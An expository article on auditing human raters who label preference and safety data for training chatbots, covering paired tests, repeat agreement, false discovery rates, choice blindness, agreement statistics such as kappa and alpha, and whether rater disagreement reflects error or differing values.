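An auditor who shows raters both halves of each pair can still check whether they recognised the pairing. Raters give their first verdict on each pair before there is anything to recognise, so the first verdicts form a small crossed-over experiment. If there is a clear gap between the two versions in the first verdicts but not in the second, the raters have probably recognised the pairs.

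Even if nobody recognises a pair, showing its halves in a fixed order can produce a false gap, because raters tire. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material may also gradually shift what raters prefer, perhaps towards responses that validate the user's feelings without reservation. Raters who work under the same conditions could drift in the same direction. The paper has no measurements from raters to support this hypothesis, but guarding against the problem takes little effort. The auditor decides at random which half comes first, then checks whether the gap is the same early and late in a shift or a contract.

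### Identical repeats

Some of the pairs should be exact duplicates, spaced like the rest. People sometimes give different verdicts on identical cases, and an auditor has to know how often this happens to interpret a discordant pair. If a rater gives different verdicts on 18% of the duplicates and 20% of the altered pairs, nearly all the discordance is ordinary inconsistency. If the figures are 6% and 20%, the altered feature is changing verdicts.

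A rater can be biased even when the net gap is zero, for example if they reward lists in cooking instructions and punish them in letters of condolence. Comparing the results with those for duplicates reveals these opposing biases. The duplicates also reveal drift, because if a rater approves more of them the second time than the first, something other than the text has changed.

### What one person's record can prove

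Finding a bias in a workforce is much easier than finding it in one member. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) studied the equivalent problem in hiring, which is how to identify individual jobs at which employers discriminate. They reanalysed three earlier experiments that had sent a handful of applications to each of many jobs, and found that employers barely discriminated at most of the jobs but discriminated heavily at a few.

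Their method uses what is known about all the employers to interpret the record of one. An earlier version, *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019), has an example from Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. An employer receives two white-named and two Black-named applications and calls back only the two white ones. An employer who ignored race and called two of the four would do that one time in six, so taken alone the record proves little. But among the employers who called back two applicants, Kline and Walters estimated that at most 56% were ignoring race, and 34% had called only the white pair. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this employer ignores race is at most

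(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 0.27

In a more recent experiment, they estimated that at least 85% of such employers discriminate. A simpler model of the same data gave 62%, so how suspicious to be depends a good deal on the model of employers used.

They used the simpler model, in which 17% of jobs discriminate against Black applicants, to estimate how well a regulator could detect discrimination by sending ten applications to each job. If the regulator investigated only when the probability of discrimination passed 80%, it would catch between 7% and 10% of the discriminating jobs and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would correctly investigate 12 to 17, wrongly investigate fewer than two, and miss more than 150 that discriminate.

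A rater can show a large gap between two versions by chance when few pairs receive different verdicts. Suppose a rater judges 40 pairs and gives both versions the same verdict in 32. Of the other eight pairs, six favour version A and two favour version B, so the net gap is 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points. A fair coin tossed eight times splits at least as unevenly as six to two in 74 of the 256 possible sequences, so the exact p-value is 0.29. If the same rater judged 400 pairs and the differing verdicts split 60 to 20, the gap would still be 10 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 100,000 tries.

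The auditor can do better than shrug at the 40 pairs. The standard error of the gap is

√[(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 40] = 0.069

or about 6.9 points. Suppose that earlier audits have shown that raters' true gaps average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points from one rater to another. A measured gap of 10 is then more likely to be a moderate bias plus bad luck than a large bias measured exactly. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the measurement towards the average:

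best estimate = 2 + [4² / (4² + 6.9²)] × (10 − 2) ≈ 4 points

The fraction in brackets is about a quarter, so the best estimate is only a quarter as far from the average as the rater's measured gap. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 11 points. With 400 pairs, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, the fraction rises to about three-quarters, and the best estimate becomes 8 points.

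The formula assumes that true gaps follow a bell curve. If most raters' gaps are near zero and a few are far from it, as with the employers in Kline and Walters' data, the formula will understate the largest gaps. Each rater's estimate also depends partly on their colleagues' results, which is reasonable when deciding whom to test further but hard to defend as grounds for dismissing anyone.

### Screening hundreds of raters

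False accusations add up when an auditor tests a whole workforce. Suppose that 450 of 500 raters have no bias and the other 50 have a true gap of 10 points. Each rater judges 40 pairs and is discordant on about a fifth of them. An exact test at the usual 5% level will flag about nine of the biased raters and eight of the unbiased ones, so nearly half the accusations are false and 41 biased raters go unnoticed. With 400 pairs each, the test catches nearly all 50, but around a quarter of the raters it flags are still unbiased.

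The expected share of accusations that are false is the false discovery rate. It depends heavily on how common the bias is. Kline and Walters show in the *Supplement to “Reasonable Doubt”* (2021) that with a conventional test it is at least

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + π]

where α is the chance of flagging an unbiased person and π is the share of people who are biased. If 1% of raters are biased and α is 5%, at least 83% of the accusations are false, even if the test never misses a biased rater.

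The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To hold the false discovery rate to 10%, the auditor ranks the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/500, the second with 0.10 × 2/500, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that falls within its limit and flags that rater and everyone ranked before them. In the example with 400 pairs, this would flag roughly 50 raters, of whom about four would be unbiased. Kline and Walters prefer to estimate the probability that each individual is biased and accuse only those above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 80%, no more than 20% of the accusations should be false, provided the model behind the probabilities is right.

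Neither remedy helps if the pairs are bad. If the padded version of an answer contains an extra fact, hundreds of careful raters will prefer it, and all of them will look biased.

An auditor can collect far more evidence about reviewers than about employers. A vacancy closes after a few weeks, and an employer who gets ten similar applications may notice. Two applicants for one job also compete with each other, whereas a reviewer can usually approve both halves of a pair. Because the auditor controls the queue, they can choose the order, add duplicates, and give new pairs to any reviewer whose results on the first 40 looked odd. The auditor has to analyze the second batch separately, because those reviewers were selected partly by chance.

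The main difficulty, apart from what to tell the raters, is time. A full set of 400 pairs requires 800 verdicts, which take about 27 hours at two minutes each. If audit cases made up 5% of a full-time rater's queue, the rater would need about three months to finish the set.

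## Do raters give the same answer twice?

Audits use exact duplicates to measure repeat agreement, the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same verdict both times. This doesn't require knowing which response is better, so it avoids the problems with gold answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their answers. The researchers wanted to know whether people prefer a chatbot that draws on stored facts about them. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to such facts and one without, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

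Tossing a coin both times would have produced the same answer 50% of the time. These comparisons should have been fairly easy, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially. Participants who had first said "much better" chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for those who had said "slightly better". One would expect this pattern, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17).

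### From agreement to error

Suppose that a rater really does prefer one response in each pair but picks the other one by mistake with probability e. Suppose also that mistakes are symmetric (equally likely whichever response the rater prefers) and independent from one occasion to the next. The two verdicts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this to 0.68 and solving for e gives

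e = [1 − √(2 × 0.68 − 1)] / 2 = (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.20

So 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20% per judgement. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, which corresponds to error rates between 32% and 13%. That range is too narrow, because it doesn't account for all the comparisons coming from only ten people.

The formula also shows how accurately a model could predict these choices. Repeat agreement of 73.9% on "much better" pairs implies an error rate of about 15%, so a model that always predicted the person's true preference would match about 85% of the labels. This limit is higher than the repeat agreement because human error can affect both answers in a repeat, but only the label when a prediction is checked. The researchers trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the "much better" verdicts. They describe this as approaching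 the repeat agreement, but it is still well below the 85% limit.

These estimates depend on several assumptions, the most doubtful being that a rater's mistakes are independent from one showing to the next. If a rater is wrong on 30% of pairs because they always choose the longer response, the formula will give an error rate of zero. Memory has a similar effect, since a rater who remembers picking A and picks it again raises the agreement rate without being any more accurate.

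Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose that raters are sure of their preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They give the same answer twice on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, which again makes 68%. But they pick the worse response on half of the hard pairs, so the average error rate is 32% instead of 20%. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs makes the formula's estimate of the error rate too low.

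Other complications make the raters look worse than they are. A rater who changed their mind over three days may have answered sincerely both times. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 disagreements may have come from raters who switched to that answer rather than to the opposite one. The 20% is best taken as a rough measure of how noisy a single label is. It is a poor guide to how many labels are wrong, because it leaves out every mistake that a rater makes consistently.

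### How the question affects consistency

Some rating tasks produce much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, no score moved by more than one point. This is a loose standard, since two scores picked at random would fall within a point of each other 52% of the time. Raters also gave the top score in 46 of the 48 checks that used identical responses.

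Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found that an expert reader was more consistent in dividing texts into segments than in labeling the segments. The reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Shvets measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the reader had devised the scheme. One reader of three myths can't represent annotators in general, but carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because a careless reader would have moved the boundaries too.

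Raters' consistency also depends on the form of the answer. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people score how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed, then score them again. It reports that their rankings of the sections were highly stable, while their exact scores were less so. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more consistent than the people, which does not make its scores more accurate. If rankings are generally steadier than scores, studies where people rate single responses on a long scale will find more inconsistency than studies where they choose between two. The best-known recent figures on inconsistent raters come from long scales.

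### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels record no real preference. They draw on survey research, particularly a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, as though they had no opinion and were making one up to be cooperative. To look for this pattern in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues needed people who had rated the same item more than once. Most preference datasets have very few such repeats, so they searched two public datasets for near-repeats.

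In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. They rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

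Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 meaning that two prompts are the same. They matched prompts that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They called a matched pair inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores in these datasets.

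| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some individual raters were very inconsistent. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

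The researchers then sorted 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference to report | 25 (57%) | The "Hello" exchange |
| Constructed preference: a judgement made up on the spot, depending on what came to mind | 14 (32%) | 87, then 54, for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
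| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political opinion |

These types are the researchers' interpretations. They had no access to what the raters were thinking and judged mainly by the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They report that content strongly predicts the type, with all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges classed as non-attitudes. This finding is close to circular, although they say they did not apply the rule mechanically. A slip of the mouse on the slider would also look exactly like a non-attitude.

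### Are the matched pairs really alike?

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, all but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different responses, as raters are supposed to do.

Even the identical responses are not exact repeats of the same test, because raters may have seen them beside different alternatives. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt at once, then two at a time from their favourite model. A plain greeting might deserve a high score next to a broken response and a middling one next to a warmer greeting. Kirk and colleagues also expected the slider to add some noise within each person's scores, because using it takes more thought than making a simple choice.

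This set-up probably also explains why PRISM's pooled rate is 19.9% while the median rater's is 56.4%. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, although a gap can also arise within a single set when a few consistent raters with many pairs pull down the pooled rate, since the median counts each rater equally. In a robustness check at the same 0.9 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent. The average difference they report, 23.7 points, also fits the larger set better. If only 136 of the 683 pairs had differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have needed to differ by around 60 points on average to produce that figure, but the 44 cases they examined closely averaged 35.

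PRISM contains only 68,371 scored responses, and participants wrote their own prompts, so the 43,933 pairs are very unlikely to be true repeats. Most are probably different responses to the same prompt, which the participant saw side by side. If the pairs were near-repeats, closer matches should have received closer scores, but the contradiction rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.6 or 1. The claim that the typical PRISM rater contradicts themself on more than half of similar items therefore looks doubtful.

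The PluriHarms pairs have a different problem, which is that two similar requests may differ in harmfulness by design. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write versions of the same request at different levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven matched pairs among the 150 requests, and they expected raters to score four of them differently. In one of those four pairs, one request is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other is about gaining the trust of teenagers. Across the four pairs, raters gave the worse request a clearly higher score in about 106 cases. The 35.7% figure counts these sensible answers as inconsistencies, and they make up nearly half of the 240 inconsistencies.

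The other three pairs are a better test, because a researcher had judged the two requests in each to be equivalent. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The share of raters whose scores were more than 30 points apart varied greatly by topic, from 5% on two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 22% on two questions about finding security flaws in software and 24% on the reactor requests.

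The averages suggest that raters' scores changed in different ways in the last two pairs. For the software questions, the average scores were almost the same (48 and 49), so people's changes largely cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the first wording averaged 80 and the second 65. Either the mention of ignored alarms shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, or the two requests were not quite equivalent. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a sizeable minority of people can change their scores a lot on a question about serious harm when only the wording changes.

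### The harm verdicts that flip

The most quoted result in the paper is that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and for each rater and theme calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

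A ratio well below 1 means that a person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, but it doesn't measure whether they would score the same request the same way twice. A theme can include both mild and appalling requests, so a rater who tells them apart will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all 90, even if both would repeat their scores exactly next week.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, so removing the inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those flips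 may not reflect consistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, on which a panel drawn from any half of the raters might reach a different majority.

The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points higher on average, and a rater's inconsistency ratio correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale stops at 100, so raters who score everything near the top might look consistent for that reason alone.

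The ratio corrects for raters who score everything near the top of the scale. A rater who gives everything about 95 has little variance within themes, but also little in random sets, so the ratio is close to 1. The top of the scale can still distort the result when a rater is severe only about some themes. Suppose two raters rank five requests about child safety in the same order, and their random sets both have a variance of 900. The lenient rater scores the requests 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, which gives a variance of 450 and a ratio of 0.5. The severe rater thinks all five are intolerable and gives each 100, for a ratio of 0. The severe rater looks perfectly consistent because the scale stops at 100, though both raters might give exactly the same scores a second time. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity, but only having raters score the same requests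 again could show how much.

The 15-point rule also has a weakness, since a rater who never scores below 90 can never break it. As a check, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each difference against the rater's own spread of differences. In a wider set of PRISM pairs, the inconsistent share fell from 54% to 46% with a cutoff of one standard deviation and to 21% with two. The result therefore depends a good deal on the definition of inconsistency. This wider set also has the same problem of mismatched responses.

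They found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted a rater's ratio to any useful extent, and the ratio varied more across themes than across raters. If that also holds for true repeats, dropping a few unreliable raters won't solve the problem.

Their practical advice still holds despite these criticisms. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% of the work adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are only enough for a rough screening, because a rater whose true repeat agreement is 80% would usually score between 65% and 95%, and about one in eight people answering at random would also reach 65%.

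### Explaining a choice they did not make

Repeating an item shows whether a rater's verdict is stable. Auditors can also ask raters for their reasons, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far those reasons can be trusted. The experiment used a method from psychology known as choice blindness. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps, and many explained in detail a choice they had not made.

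Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After choosing the better response from a pair, participants often had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one." For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected.

Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The justification page then showed the other response, which included the false claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

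Some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting to it. Two language models coded the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said they had not chosen that response. Eleven people did so at least once, and nine others described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although some of those may have worked it out only when asked. Some justifications also fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that part of the first judgement had survived. Wu excluded only pairs in which the two texts were nearly identical, so some of the remaining pairs may have been similar enough that participants had little preference to defend.

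The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly and can give a fluent reason for either response. Wu treats the result as evidence that the labels themselves are unstable, but the swap came after participants had chosen. In ordinary annotation, the software would already have recorded the label correctly, and the experiment does not show that participants would have chosen differently if asked again.

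This is a serious problem for developers who use raters' written reasons to check their work or train a model. A sensible explanation is weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing, or even that they clicked on the response they intended. Asking raters to confirm a choice on a later screen, with the alternative out of sight, probably won't catch many misclicks either. Auditors should hide earlier verdicts when they repeat an item, as the memory researchers did, because in earlier experiments cited by Wu, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices.

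### Could strain push verdicts in one direction?

If raters' inconsistency is random, it mostly cancels out across thousands of labels. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain pushes raters in the same direction, towards responses that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice, and that bias would not cancel out.

There is good evidence that content moderators and safety labellers work under psychological strain, but much less about people who rank chatbot responses. Ranking could itself cause strain when the conversations concern abuse or suicide, and strain could carry over from other work if the same people spend part of the week labelling violent content. The paper only proposes an audit and doesn't test whether strain alters verdicts.

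It does show how such a drift would add up. If a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall preference for that response rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, that makes 3 points, so a response that would have won half of its comparisons wins 53%. Labels from the same workforce would also add less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered samples gives

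1,000 / [1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 48

independent raters' worth of information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

The planned pilot study would measure how three versions of one open model respond to people in distress. That would not settle the question either, because a model can become more soothing for many reasons, including a deliberate choice by its developer, and no one can tell from its responses what state the raters were in.

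Repeated items would test the idea more directly. An auditor could choose pairs with one comforting and one more practical response, show them to raters early in a contract and again after weeks of distressing work, and count the changes in each direction. Random error should produce about as many changes towards comfort as away from it. A second group, working on neutral material, would show whether practice alone causes a shift towards comfort. If raters change their verdict on 32% of pairs, as in the memory study, about 100 repeats would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point shift. Detecting a 3-point shift across a whole workforce would take about 2,800 repeats, and more if colleagues tend to change in the same direction.

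## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference of values?

Two raters can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree because of a mistake, a misreading of the instructions or a difference of values. Developers usually reduce the disagreement to a single number, and they can't tell from that number which of these caused it.

### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters, A and B, label the same 100 chatbot responses:

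| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 70 | 10 |
| **A: unsafe** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 responses. But each of them calls 80% of the responses safe, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. The expected agreement would then be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa gives credit only for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

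Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half of the responses unsafe, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters. It copes with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one:

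α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. By a common convention, a value below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found agreement far below that level among three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The highest alpha was 0.21, for active listening. For "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance.

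Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, others scored it low. This can happen without the psychiatrists ranking the responses in opposite orders, because a steady gap between their scores can push alpha below zero by itself. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. If A had given every response a 4 and C had given every response a 2, their alpha would be about −1.

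### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

High agreement is no proof of accuracy either. Imagine two panels of five raters, in which every rater is wrong on 20% of items. On one panel the raters err independently. On the other they share a bias, so all five are wrong on the same items. The first panel's majority is wrong only when at least three raters err at once:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

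| | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 5.8% | 20% |
| Any two raters agree | 68% | 100% |
| Kappa (if half the items are unsafe and errors are equally common in both halves) | 0.36 | 1 |

A developer who chose between these panels by kappa would pick the one that is wrong more than three times as often. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) recommends checking a sample of the agreed labels against what the developer wanted. This works if the person checking doesn't share the panel's bias.

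Faulty labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, consider labels that are right on 90% of items. A perfect model would match the labels on 90% of items. A model that is right on only 80% of items would match them just as often if it repeated all the labels' mistakes and added an equal number of its own.

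### Estimating each rater's errors

Some raters are better than others, and a plain majority vote ignores this. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. For safe and unsafe responses it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each response as the provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater with it, and work out how often that rater calls a safe response unsafe and an unsafe one safe.
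3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until they stop changing.

Suppose one rater turns out to be right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. The good rater calls a response unsafe and the other two call it safe. If half of all responses are unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are

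(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

or a probability of 80%, so the good rater outvotes the other two.

Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The five raters with a shared bias violate this assumption completely. The procedure takes their majority answer as the provisional truth, and because all five match it, each gets an error rate of zero. If a sixth rater joined and got every item right, the procedure would estimate that rater's error rate at 20%. Resnick and colleagues note that independence often fails in practice, and that the method's output can improve on a majority vote but is still a proxy for the truth.

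Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that there is one right answer, so a perfectly consistent rater with unusual values looks just like a bad rater.

### One true answer, or one for each person

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model that leaves this open. In its simpler version, a verdict has four parts:

verdict = true answer + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary variation

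Item difficulty is anything about the case that would mislead most people, such as an ambiguous sentence. Rater tendency is a lasting habit or weakness, such as strictness or ignorance of housing law. Momentary variation covers tiredness and distraction, which make one person's answers differ from day to day. The model adds these parts on an underlying scale and converts the sum into the probability of a correct label.

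The other version gives every rater a true answer of their own:

rater's true answer = shared answer + personal interpretation

One rater prefers the friendly phone call because they think a tenant should stay on good terms with the landlord. In the first version, this rater may be making an error. In the second, they are making one only if they would reject their own choice on reflection.

Chew and colleagues tried both versions on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators labeled whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

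When the researchers treated the consensus label as the truth, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between the four annotators (0.30). The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified those items from the annotations themselves. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The annotators may each have had their own consistent way of interpreting the items, or some may just have been more self-critical than others.

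To choose between the two versions, the researchers looked at who accepted whose labels. If most rejections come down to the item, the annotators are probably aiming at one answer and finding some cases hard. If rejections depend on who wrote the label and on which two people are involved, the annotators probably hold different views that are each coherent. Judges accepted about 90% of the labels in VariErr, and the acceptance rate varied as follows:

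| Source of variation | Variance | Acceptance rate, one standard deviation either side of average |
|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| The judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| The author of the label | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
| The pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better, but their own criterion only partly supports this. It requires the variances for authors and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, and they are much smaller. The judges do differ a lot, but a judge who is strict with everybody may still interpret the sentences the same way as the others. With four annotators, all of these estimates except the one for items are also unreliable. In VariErr, it looks as though some sentences were hard for everyone and the annotators also applied different standards.

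How much of the variation in ratings comes from the annotators rather than the items will vary with the task. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), annotators rated published evaluations of AI systems. Differences between items accounted for more of the variation than differences between annotators in five of seven categories.

### What a single forced choice hides

Most preference datasets have nothing like VariErr's second round. They record a forced choice between two responses, often without a note of who made it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such labels cannot show why people disagree. If half of the labels favour A and half favour B, at least three explanations fit equally well:

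| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An anonymous dataset contains only the first column of figures. A developer who asks some raters the same question twice can identify lasting disagreement, which is the difference between the first two columns. If two raters disagree on 45% of comparisons and a single rater contradicts themself on 32%, then 13 of the 45 points are persistent. A developer who also offers a "no preference" button can tell the other two explanations apart.

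The proof, like the earlier formula for repeat agreement, assumes that a rater's slips are independent. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data, and they acknowledge that persistent disagreement can come from a lasting bias rather than a meaningful difference of views.

### Identity and belief

Disagreement that follows who the raters are or what they believe is unlikely to be mere carelessness. In an early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative participants also rated those posts as less racist (−0.44). Race mattered less. Black participants found the posts about 0.3 standard deviations more offensive than white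 participants did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

The researchers also expected white raters to find posts in African American English more toxic than Black raters did. They found no significant difference in how offensive the two groups rated the posts (0.14 standard deviations, p > 0.1). Only about 83 of the participants were Black, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 0.37 standard deviations. But race also made no detectable difference in a second study with 270 such posts, where conservative raters did find the posts more offensive and more racist. A developer who balances a panel by race may therefore still end up with one that over-represents some beliefs.

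For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender to judge the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. The researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so the gaps might be different for ordinary images.

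These differences between individuals are small, but they can change a panel's decision. In simulations of five-rater panels, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else would probably have passed, out of 450 in the "bias" category.

Rastogi and colleagues compared ethnic groups rather than countries. DICES-990, a dataset described in *SimBench* (2025), allows a comparison between countries because the 173 raters who judged the safety of its 990 chatbot conversations came from the United States and India. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES as evidence that demographic factors predict disagreement about safety, but those factors include age, gender and education as well as country.

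*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. It also warns against predicting a person's labels from their group. For example, the three psychiatrists shared a profession and a training session but still differed by up to 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

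### A different reading or a different preference?

A developer can investigate whether raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently by borrowing a method from exam designers, who check whether a question is harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. They call this differential item functioning. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) tests for it by estimating each question's difficulty separately for two groups, putting the estimates on a common scale and comparing them.

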